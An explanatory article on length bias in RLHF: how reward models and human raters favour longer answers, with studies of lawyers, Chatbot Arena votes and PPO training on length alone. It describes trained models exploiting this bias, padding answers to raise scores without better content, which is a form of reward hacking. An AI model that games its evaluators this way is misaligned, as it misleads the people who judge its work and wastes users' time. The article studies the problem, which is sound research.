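# Length bias in reward models and the limited time evaluators have to check answers

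## How human judgments become a training signal, and where length enters

Length bias is a tendency to favor longer answers more than their content justifies. The term comes up mostly in the training of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers train them on judgments about which of two answers is better. Some of those judgments come from people and some from other models that imitate people, and both can favor longer answers. After this training, chatbots tend to give longer answers, and it is unclear how much the extra text helps the reader.

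One explanation for length bias is that evaluators have too little time to check answers. They can see at a glance that an answer is long, but finding out whether it is right can take minutes or hours and sometimes requires expert knowledge. An evaluator with many comparisons to make might therefore judge correctness by length. Testing this explanation requires knowing where human judgments enter the training process and what happens to them afterwards.

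### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The process is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early application to language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models that summarize Reddit posts. Most later descriptions follow the version used for InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on its GPT-3 model and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

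A language model trained only on web text continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. So OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the later steps start from the resulting SFT model.

Next, a rater, meaning a person who judges or compares model answers, reads a prompt and several answers to it, then ranks the answers. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 possible pairs. Each pair, labeled with the answer the rater preferred, is called a preference pair.

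A preference pair records which answer the rater preferred but not by how much, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a weakness of the format. It also doesn't record why the rater preferred that answer or whether they read to the end. The raters are usually not the people who wrote the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that their raters had to infer what the author wanted from the prompt alone.

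Human choices are too slow and expensive to supply during training itself, where a model may produce many thousands of answers. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. In InstructGPT the reward model was a copy of an SFT model without its final layer (the part that picks the next word) and with an output for the score instead. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

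$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

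Only the difference between scores counts. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a score as an absolute measure of quality. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the following quantity, averaged over all the preference pairs, is as small as they can make it:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

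with $y_w$ the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The quantity is large when the losing answer has the higher score and shrinks toward zero as the winner pulls ahead.

Length can enter at this step because the formula does not depend on why an answer won. Any feature that helps predict the winner can receive weight in the score. Suppose a reward model can detect only which of two answers is longer, and the longer one wins 55 pairs out of 100. The best fit then scores the longer answer $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2 points, higher in every pair. A real reward model processes the whole text and may find much better predictors, but if length still helps predict the label once those are accounted for, the fit will tend to give it some weight.

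The last step is the reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (in InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \Big]$$

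where $D$ is the set of prompts, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the SFT model would have given the same answer. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and over the answers the model writes. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, between the two models, and it is zero when they behave identically. The number $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. (Some InstructGPT models had a further term, which kept them good at predicting ordinary web text.)

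Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto one type of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind the reward model saw during its own training. Neither reason is specific to length. The penalty applies to a longer answer only to the extent that the SFT model would have been unlikely to write it.

How hard does this objective push on a small difference in score? Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the model that would maximize it exactly:

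$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. It follows that if one answer leads another by some gap in score, training multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. Put in the 0.2 points from the crude example and a $\beta$ of 0.04, the setting that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used in their standard runs. The multiplier is $e^5$, about 148. Two answers that the SFT model was equally likely to write now stand at 148 to 1, from raters who leaned 55 to 45. Real training need not reach this optimum, and the scale of the scores differs between reward models, so the figure of 148 is only an illustration. Still, a slight lean in the labels does not have to stay slight in the trained model.

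Developers usually repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the newest model's answers, refitting the reward model and training again. If the model has grown wordier, the next round of raters compares wordier answers. In some pipelines, an automated judge, which is a language model prompted to compare answers, replaces the rater, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that its biases may pass into the data. "Evaluator" here means a rater, a reward model or an automated judge. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes it alongside imitation of examples and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can verify the result. RLHF matters most for tasks where no program can do this and somebody has to judge the answer.

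### Quality, the rating and the score

The pipeline involves three easily confused quantities, which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) label in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. $R^*$ is what the developers really want, such as a working program or a correct answer. Experts without a time limit can usually establish it, but this is too expensive for large-scale training. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the judgment developers collect in practice, typically from one person with limited time. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the reward used in training, which in most pipelines is the score of a reward model fitted to human judgments.

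The rating differs from true quality when a rater misses an error or misreads what the user wanted. The score differs from the rating when the reward model mispredicts the rater's judgment. The right fix for errors on long answers depends on which of these causes them. If the errors come from raters, a more accurate reward model will only copy them more faithfully. Giving raters another ten minutes per answer may do little if the reward model is the source.

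For many prompts $R^*$ is unclear, and length is a large part of the reason. Stiennon and colleagues note that a summary can be shorter or cover more, and they call the choice of trade-off "an arbitrary decision". They dealt with this by fixing a range of lengths, giving raters detailed instructions and monitoring how often raters and researchers agreed. Someone who prefers the fuller of two accurate summaries has not made a mistake. However, whether a piece of code or an answer to a factual question is correct does not depend on its length.

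### Why a length correlation does not prove length bias

Length correlation is the statistical association between an answer's length and its score, whatever the cause. Length bias is the part of an evaluator's preference for longer answers that better content does not explain. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) similarly treats length bias in reward models as giving long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are.

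Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and a rater compares these two answers:

- "About seven minutes."
- "About seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one. Start timing when the water boils."

The rater picks the second answer, and because it is longer, the choice adds to the correlation between length and preference in the data. The second answer is also better, since it covers the hard yolk and explains when to start the clock. A careful cook with plenty of time to decide would probably choose it too, so the choice doesn't suggest bias. The second answer could instead have been "Great question! Boiling an egg is easy once you know the timing. The time you want is about seven minutes, so aim for roughly seven minutes." This version is several times as long as the short answer but gives the same information. A rater who still picks it has some reason other than better information,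 though that reason might be the friendly tone rather than the length.

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) infers from a correlation between scores and lengths that the reward model contradicts human intent, on the ground that length alone should not determine helpfulness. That premise is fair, but the same correlation would appear if the longer answers were more helpful, so the conclusion needs separate evidence about their content. The absence of a correlation doesn't rule out length bias either, because an evaluator with a strong bias could produce none if the long answers in a dataset happened to be poor.

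Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, put the distinction into formulas. Let $W$ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and let $R$ be the score. The correlational quantity compares the long answers in a dataset with the short ones:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W = 0]$$

The causal quantity compares two versions of the same answer:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

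where $X$ is the prompt and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are a long and a short version, alike in every other respect. Only the causal quantity bears directly on length bias.

It is hard to produce two versions of an answer that differ only in length. Reber and colleagues have a language model rewrite each answer, then rewrite the result back, so that side effects such as corrected typos should appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel. This works if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. That is a strong assumption for length, because a model told to lengthen an answer will tend to add facts, and one told to shorten it will tend to drop some. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) uses the term "information mass" for what comes with the extra words. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) statistically estimates which answer an automated judge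 would have chosen if both had been equally long. That correction may also remove credit for useful detail that made an answer longer. Every measurement of length bias therefore depends on a decision about what counts as content.

### Three claims and their rivals

The idea that hurried evaluators make chatbots wordy contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Evaluators favor length beyond what content justifies.** The best test is a choice between answers that differ in length and hardly at all in substance.
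2. **Training exploits this.** If so, answers should grow and scores should rise during RLHF without a matching gain in quality.
3. **The cause is short checking time.** Checking time is the time an evaluator has, or takes, to judge an answer. On this account a rater who cannot check falls back on cheap cues, features such as length, formatting or a confident tone that are visible without checking the content. The effect should grow with checking cost, the time and skill needed to find out whether an answer is right.

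The first two claims could be true even if the third is false. Reward models might learn a length bias that has nothing to do with evaluators being rushed, and training would still exploit it.

There are three rival explanations. Longer answers may be better, in which case raters are right to choose them and much of the length correlation involves no bias. People may like detail for its own sake, and would still choose the longer answer if they had unlimited time. Or raters may prefer longer answers only slightly, and the reward model exaggerates that preference; Singhal and colleagues mostly blame reward models. In Lambert's account, RLHF lengthens answers both because average users often like longer, complete answers and because such answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people "evaluating them quickly".

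More than one of these claims can be true at once, for different prompts or even for the same rater, but they predict different things when the time available or the difficulty of checking changes. A rater can check everything in the egg answers within seconds, so lack of time wouldn't explain a steady preference for the padded one. The third claim predicts the same preference when a rater has three minutes to compare two forty-line proofs.

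## Do human raters prefer longer answers?

Raters tend to choose the longer of two answers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this preference is due to length itself. They changed which of two documents was longer and asked the same practicing lawyers to judge again.

### Making the weaker document the longer one

The researchers recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of 10 years in practice, and gave them 30 tasks typical of large US law firms, such as drafting a closing checklist or analyzing a court's order. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had written documents for each task at three levels, labeled excellent, good and intermediate. For each level, the prompt specified the same degree of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. Across 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers chose the better document, meaning the one written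 to the higher specification, 66.9% of the time.

Trying to make a model's answers deeper and more complete also makes them longer. On a typical task, the excellent documents were about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and in 99.3% of the pairs the document intended to be better was also longer. The lawyers picked the shorter document about a third of the time, so they were not simply choosing by length. Still, their 66.9% agreement with the intended order could come from noticing better analysis, from favoring longer text, or from both.

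To separate the two, Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent document and had the model write a new version of the good one, to the same lower specification but longer than the excellent document by about as much as the original had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,500 words and the good one 1,100, the target for the new version would be about 1,900. Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 judgments of these new pairs, each matched to a pair that the same lawyer had judged before.

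| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent document wins when longer | Excellent document wins when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent vs. intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent vs. good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The excellent document went from clearly winning to slightly losing. The overall drop is about 27 points (95% confidence interval 11 to 41).

Yang and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much of the original lead went with length. Let $L$ be what the excellent document gains from being longer and $Q$ what it gains from everything else. Then

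$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are its win rates before and after the reversal. Half the difference between the two rates gives $L$, which is 13.3 points. Their average is 57.0%, so $Q$ is 7.0 points. The excellent document originally led a coin toss by 20.3 points, and on this estimate about two-thirds of that lead went with length. With equal lengths it would win 57% of the time.

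These estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 5.7 to 20.5 points for $L$ and 0.7 to 13.2 points for $Q$. Length could account for anywhere from somewhat less than half of the lead to nearly all of it. The intervals also don't account for possible similarity between judgments on the same task, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

In the model, being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. This assumption may not hold, because the researchers matched the gap in words and not in proportion. For example, if the excellent document has 2,000 words and its rival has 1,000, the rival in the reversed pair has 3,000. The excellent document goes from twice as long as its rival to two-thirds as long, so its disadvantage is proportionally smaller than its original advantage. If lawyers respond to proportions, 13.3 points is too low for the original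 pairs.

The size of the gap may not matter much, though. In the original data, the lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest word gaps, 67.1% and 70.7% in the two middle quarters, and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest gaps (at least 962 words). Yang and colleagues found no clear trend and suggest that lawyers may respond more to which document is longer than to how much longer it is. This counts slightly against the view that the extra words won votes on merit, since a thousand extra words of useful analysis should win more votes than a hundred.

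### Did the longer documents deserve to win?

The reversal does not hold content fixed. The lengthened version probably covers more issues, so a lawyer may be right to prefer it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their $L$ measures whatever goes with length, and that some of this may be substance. $L$ could also understate the effect of length if the model padded the new version to reach its word count and made it worse.

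In the other half of the study, lawyers scored single documents against a rubric, a checklist of points that legal experts had written for the task. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent documents with intermediate ones, criterion by criterion, the excellent document earned more points in 14.1% of comparisons, fewer in 10.5% and the same in 75.4%. In the five rubrics they examined closely, 67 of the 84 items matched the six qualities in the prompt, and most of those concerned completeness. So a document twice as long earned very little extra credit on checklists that were mostly about covering the right points.

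I take that as evidence, though not strong evidence, that the lawyers' preference outran the content.

A rubric can miss qualities its author did not think of, and Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognize qualities such as depth and persuasive force but rarely write them down. The rubric scores also come from the original documents. Scores for the lengthened versions would be more direct evidence of whether they had improved.

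### How long the lawyers took

The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 minutes for scoring one document with a rubric. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons may be faster partly because lawyers use shortcuts such as favoring the longer document.

Two minutes is a short time to compare these documents. In half of the pairs, one document was at least 595 words longer than the other. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for an adult reading nonfiction, the extra words alone take about two and a half minutes. A lawyer who finished in 1.92 minutes would have had to read them at 310 words a minute, with no time left for the rest of either document.

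However, each lawyer saw the same three documents in three comparisons, so every document came up twice, and by the third comparison the lawyer had already seen both. A lawyer who spent eight minutes on the first pair and a minute or two on each of the others would fit the reported median. The average over all evaluations, comparisons and rubric scores together, is 4.8 minutes, which is above both medians, so some judgments took much longer than the typical one.

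Even so, three comparisons at the median pace take less than six minutes. The reported ratios and word gaps suggest that the three documents totaled roughly 4,500 words, or almost 19 minutes of reading, so many lawyers probably skimmed. They didn't have to, since the instructions encouraged them to stay under 20 minutes per judgment, ten times what they typically used.

If hurry causes the preference for longer answers, quicker judgments should favor length more. Yang and colleagues split the evaluations at the median time and found that the faster ones favored the better document 64.9% of the time and the slower ones 70.8%. Because the better document was nearly always the longer one, the slower judgments also favored length more. This goes against the simplest version of the hurry explanation but does not refute it, because the lawyers set their own pace, and the slower ones may have chosen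 the longer document for its analysis while the faster ones chose it for its length.

The difference by experience is ambiguous in the same way. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the better, longer document 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. The senior lawyers may have cared less about length, or they may have valued something other than the six qualities in the prompt.

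### Ordinary users and public votes

Lawyers judging legal documents are an unusual group. There is far more evidence about ordinary chatbot answers, but it is weaker because it comes from observing people's choices, not from experiments.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that the longer answer wins in 58% of the preference pairs in Anthropic's HH dataset, a widely used public collection of human choices between chatbot answers. The preferred answer also tends to be longer in the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD datasets that Singhal and colleagues used. With a 58% skew, the crude reward model from the earlier example, which detects only length, would score the longer answer about 0.32 points higher. But like any correlation with length, the skew alone is not evidence of bias.

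Larger differences in length go with larger differences in votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows users two unlabeled answers and asks which they prefer, with the option of declaring a tie. An answer that was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. A gap of 2,000 tokens is well over a thousand words, so in some of these pairs the shorter answer may be a refusal or a one-line reply.

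Scale AI also found that users favored answers that took longer to load, and suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more careful thought. If so, the wait itself influenced their preferences, apart from what the answers said. However, Scale AI warns that factors missing from its analysis could explain the pattern.

The best-known analysis of this kind concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

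$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models. The $z$ terms are the differences between their answers in length, lists, headers and bold text, and the $\gamma$ terms are the weights that best fit the votes. Each difference is relative. For length it is

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

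which LMSYS then rescales so that the weights are comparable. Twenty extra tokens hardly count between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but they count heavily between answers of 20 and 40.

In April 2025 the site's operators, by then called LMArena, published a second fit, which also covered emojis and tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives nearly the same weight for length:

| Fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
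|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| April 2025 | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

Length has the largest weight in both fits. In the second, a very positive tone has a weight of only 0.029, and emojis have almost none. If LMSYS rescaled the variables in the usual way, so that one unit is one standard deviation, length's weight of 0.249 means that when two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of the time. Lists have a larger weight, 0.111, when the regression omits length, probably because answers with lists tend to be long.

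An effect of this size can move a model several places. These are some of the changes in rank that LMSYS reported in 2024:

| Model | No control | Length only | Length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, ranked high partly because their answers were long and heavily formatted. The top model stayed first in every version of the ranking.

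This is better evidence than a raw skew. Because the regression gives each model its own strength, the weight on length does not simply reflect better models writing more. It comes from whether a model does better when its answer is unusually long relative to its opponent's. That such a correction matters is clear from a blog analysis by ascl1u of 140,000 Arena votes, in which the weight on word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when the two models were evenly matched. (The scale differs from LMSYS's, so only the fall is informative.)

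The regression cannot hold the content of an answer fixed. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where one model works through the steps. The steps make the answer longer and also more likely to be right, but the regression counts the resulting votes as an effect of length. LMSYS calls its analysis observational for this reason and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

The effect of length on votes also seems to depend on the task. Arena, as the site is now called, noted in its *Leaderboard Changelog* in August 2025 that style affects votes differently when models search the web, so it returned the search leaderboard to the plain formula by default. In May 2026 Arena added a correction to several leaderboards after finding that voters in one type of comparison favored whichever answer was on the left. Position has nothing to do with quality, so something other than the answers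 influenced at least some of those votes.

In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a similar site run by the French government. They warn that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting, or may choose by length, tone or formatting, but they did not measure this.

### Longer answers with mistakes in them

When raters choose a long answer that is wrong, extra substance is a less convincing explanation for their choice. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 517 programming questions from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers and judged 77% of them verbose. Participants in a user study still preferred the ChatGPT answer 35% of the time, citing its comprehensiveness and well-articulated style. They overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers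 39% of the time.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answers only 35% of the time and noticed its misinformation more often than they missed it, so the study does not prove that users fall for wordy, wrong answers, although people sometimes cite it as proof. The rates of preference and missed errors also do not show how often someone chose an answer because they had missed its error. The human and ChatGPT answers differed in tone and organization as well as length, so the study cannot isolate the effect of length. It does show that an answer can seem thorough to a reader who has failed to notice that part of it is false. The error rate comes from a 2023 model and is long out of date.

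In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji created answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short. Being too short is a real fault, but readers can see it immediately, while they may have to look something up to find a factual error.

### The case for longer answers

Some requests need a long answer. One legal task in JudgmentBench is to name the form a company should file for a contested proxy statement. Its rubric has two criteria, and a short reply can satisfy the request completely. Another task is to write an email explaining to a client what it may and may not do between signing a deal and closing it. That rubric has 26 criteria. A short email would almost certainly leave out something the client needs, and a lawyer would be right to mark it down for that.

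Another reason to trust the preferences of Chatbot Arena's voters is that, unlike most raters, they wrote the questions themselves. An Arena user who asks about a medication and prefers the answer that also covers side effects is reporting their own preference. If a regression adjusts for length as a matter of style, the model that met that preference loses credit for doing so. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. But while users know how much detail they want, they often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to tell whether the detail is correct.

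*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* argues most directly that longer answers win because they carry more information. In its experiments, answers that GPT-4 wrote when told to be comprehensive beat its ordinary answers, which in turn beat brief ones. But an answer pasted three times in a row lost to a single copy, and long answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. A judge that simply rewarded length would have preferred both of these longer kinds of answer.

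The pasted answers triple the length without changing the information, which neither the lawyers' experiment nor the Arena regression does. But word-for-word repetition is easy to spot, and a judge that rejects it might still prefer the padded egg answer, which says one thing in several different ways. The judge was also GPT-4 rather than a person. In one of the paper's examples, about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose the much longer answer and the human voters chose the shorter one.

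## How a reward model learns length, and how much of the RLHF gain is length

The claim that much of the gain from RLHF comes from longer answers goes back mainly to *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024). Earlier researchers had noticed that answers get longer during RLHF, but they largely dismissed this as a quirk of PPO, the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement remains after accounting for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) still cites their paper when it gives length as a recurring example of a flaw in reward models.

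### Where the labels came from

They ran the pipeline on three public datasets of preference pairs. WebGPT has about 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, and recruited raters chose the better answer in each pair. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies, which no human compared. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the one it wrote after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" automatically counts as worse.

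The preferred answer is the longer one 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Short checking time cannot have caused the skew in RLCD, because nobody checked the answers. Its rejected answers came from a model told to be unhelpful, which probably made them shorter. Stack Exchange users do judge answers, but they choose what to read and have no quota to meet. Time pressure applies most naturally to recruited raters like those who labeled WebGPT, which has the smallest skew of the three datasets.

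### What the reward models learned

For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model built on LLaMA 7B, a small language model, and tested it on pairs it had not seen. They also sampled eight answers to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and score across the eight, and averaged the correlations over prompts. Because each correlation compares answers to the same prompt, the average does not simply reflect that some questions need longer answers than others.

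| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of its scores with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing the data by length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

WebGPT's preference data has the weakest skew toward longer answers, yet its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length. The correlation is 0.72, so length accounts for about half of the variation in scores among answers to the same question. The model is also the least accurate, only six points better than always picking the longer answer. A larger, 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate.

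To find out how this happens, Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training. They took the gap between the score of the preferred answer and the score of the other one,

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

and averaged it over several passes through the data. A large positive gap means the reward model confidently agrees with the label, and a large negative gap means it confidently disagrees. Most gaps stayed close to zero, so most pairs taught the reward model very little. The researchers then grouped pairs by their average gap and checked how often the preferred answer in each group was the longer one.

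The further the reward model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one, the more often the preferred answer was longer. When the model was confidently wrong, the preferred answer was usually shorter. Its confident predictions therefore mostly followed length, whether they were right or wrong. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, has an outsized effect on what the reward model learns.

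The confident errors are the stronger evidence of length bias in this result. When a rater preferred the longer answer, it may have been better, and the reward model may have detected what made it better. But if the rater chose the shorter answer and the reward model still scored the longer one far higher, better content is a less likely explanation for the score, unless the rater made a mistake.

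Singhal and colleagues next removed pairs until, at each length difference, the preferred answer was the longer one half the time. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between reward and length but left the reward model barely more accurate than chance. Raters had preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, so balancing needs to discard only a little over a tenth of the data, and that loss is probably not the main reason for the low accuracy. This reward model seems to have learned mostly length from the raters' choices. The Stack reward model also lost its length correlation but stayed well above chance, so it had other features to learn.

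On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. Even when longer and shorter answers win equally often, a reward model can still favor a feature that comes with length. If it learns to reward specific advice, for example, answers with more advice will score higher and also be longer.

The researchers also added pairs to the data in which an answer to the question asked is preferred to an answer to a different question. On WebGPT, the length correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy went from 61.5% to 62.5%. A reward model can therefore predict the same raters' choices equally well with about half the length correlation, so at least some of the original correlation came from how the reward model learned.

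### Splitting the reward gain by length

During PPO, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Scores rose as well. Singhal and colleagues separated the part of the rise that came with longer answers from the part that did not, in four steps:

1. Collect answers from the SFT model and from the model after PPO, and score them all with the reward model.
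2. Sort the answers into bins 20 tokens wide, so that each bin holds answers of similar length.
3. In each bin, subtract the SFT model's average score from the PPO model's average score.
4. Average these differences, giving bins with more answers more weight.

In symbols, the non-length gain is

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers and $\bar r_b$ is a model's average score in that bin. Suppose answers of 100 tokens score 0 and answers of 200 tokens score 1, whichever model wrote them. A model that moves from 100 tokens to 200 gains a full point, but its non-length gain is zero.

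| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.82 points on WebGPT corresponds to winning 69% of comparisons, and a lead of 0.02 points to winning 50.5%. By its own reward model's scores, the trained model had hardly improved at any given length.

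The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks. After PPO, few WebGPT or Stack answers were as short as the SFT model's, so the two models shared few length bins. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The share of the gain not associated with length rose to 15.1% on WebGPT and 56.5% on Stack, and fell to 19.1% on RLCD. Length is still associated with most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. Stack's non-length share may be higher partly because its answers started near the maximum length and had little room to grow.

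The method also counts any improvement that makes an answer longer as a length gain. One WebGPT question is about which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model incorrectly answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After PPO, the model gave a much longer answer that correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then went through the other options. In another example, about why adults don't roll out of bed, the longer answer mostly adds guesses to the reason the SFT model had already given. The method treats the added length in both examples the same way.

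Finally, the two models' answers in a bin may be to different questions. A 150-token answer might be unusually long for the SFT model and unusually short for the PPO model, so the SFT model's answers in that bin may be to harder questions than the PPO model's.

Singhal and colleagues also tried to limit length during PPO, for example by rescaling the scores, subtracting a penalty for length or leaving long answers out of the updates. Answers were still longer than the SFT model's, and scores were always lower than under ordinary PPO. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise properly with the length penalty. Rescaling the scores on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, yet automated judges preferred its answers to ordinary PPO's 49% of the time, so by that measure the extra hundred tokens made almost no difference.

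### Training on length alone

If longer answers bring most of the reward, a reward for length alone might work nearly as well. To test this, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward contains no information about what the answer says. As a further comparison, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won against the SFT model, with the average length in tokens.

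| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length alone, without the KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on the reward model. Each figure comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about two points, so a difference as small as 56% versus 58% could easily be chance. Still, a reward model fitted to thousands of human choices should have clearly beaten a formula that counts tokens.

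On WebGPT, the longest-of-eight answers were longer than the length-trained model's answers but won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-trained model's won 56%. RLCD shows the same pattern. The judges were therefore not simply choosing the longer text, and training on length must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. The SFT model would assign very low probability to repetition and other nonsense, so the model being trained has to fill the space with fluent description to get a high reward at a low penalty. When they removed the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew longer and won less often.

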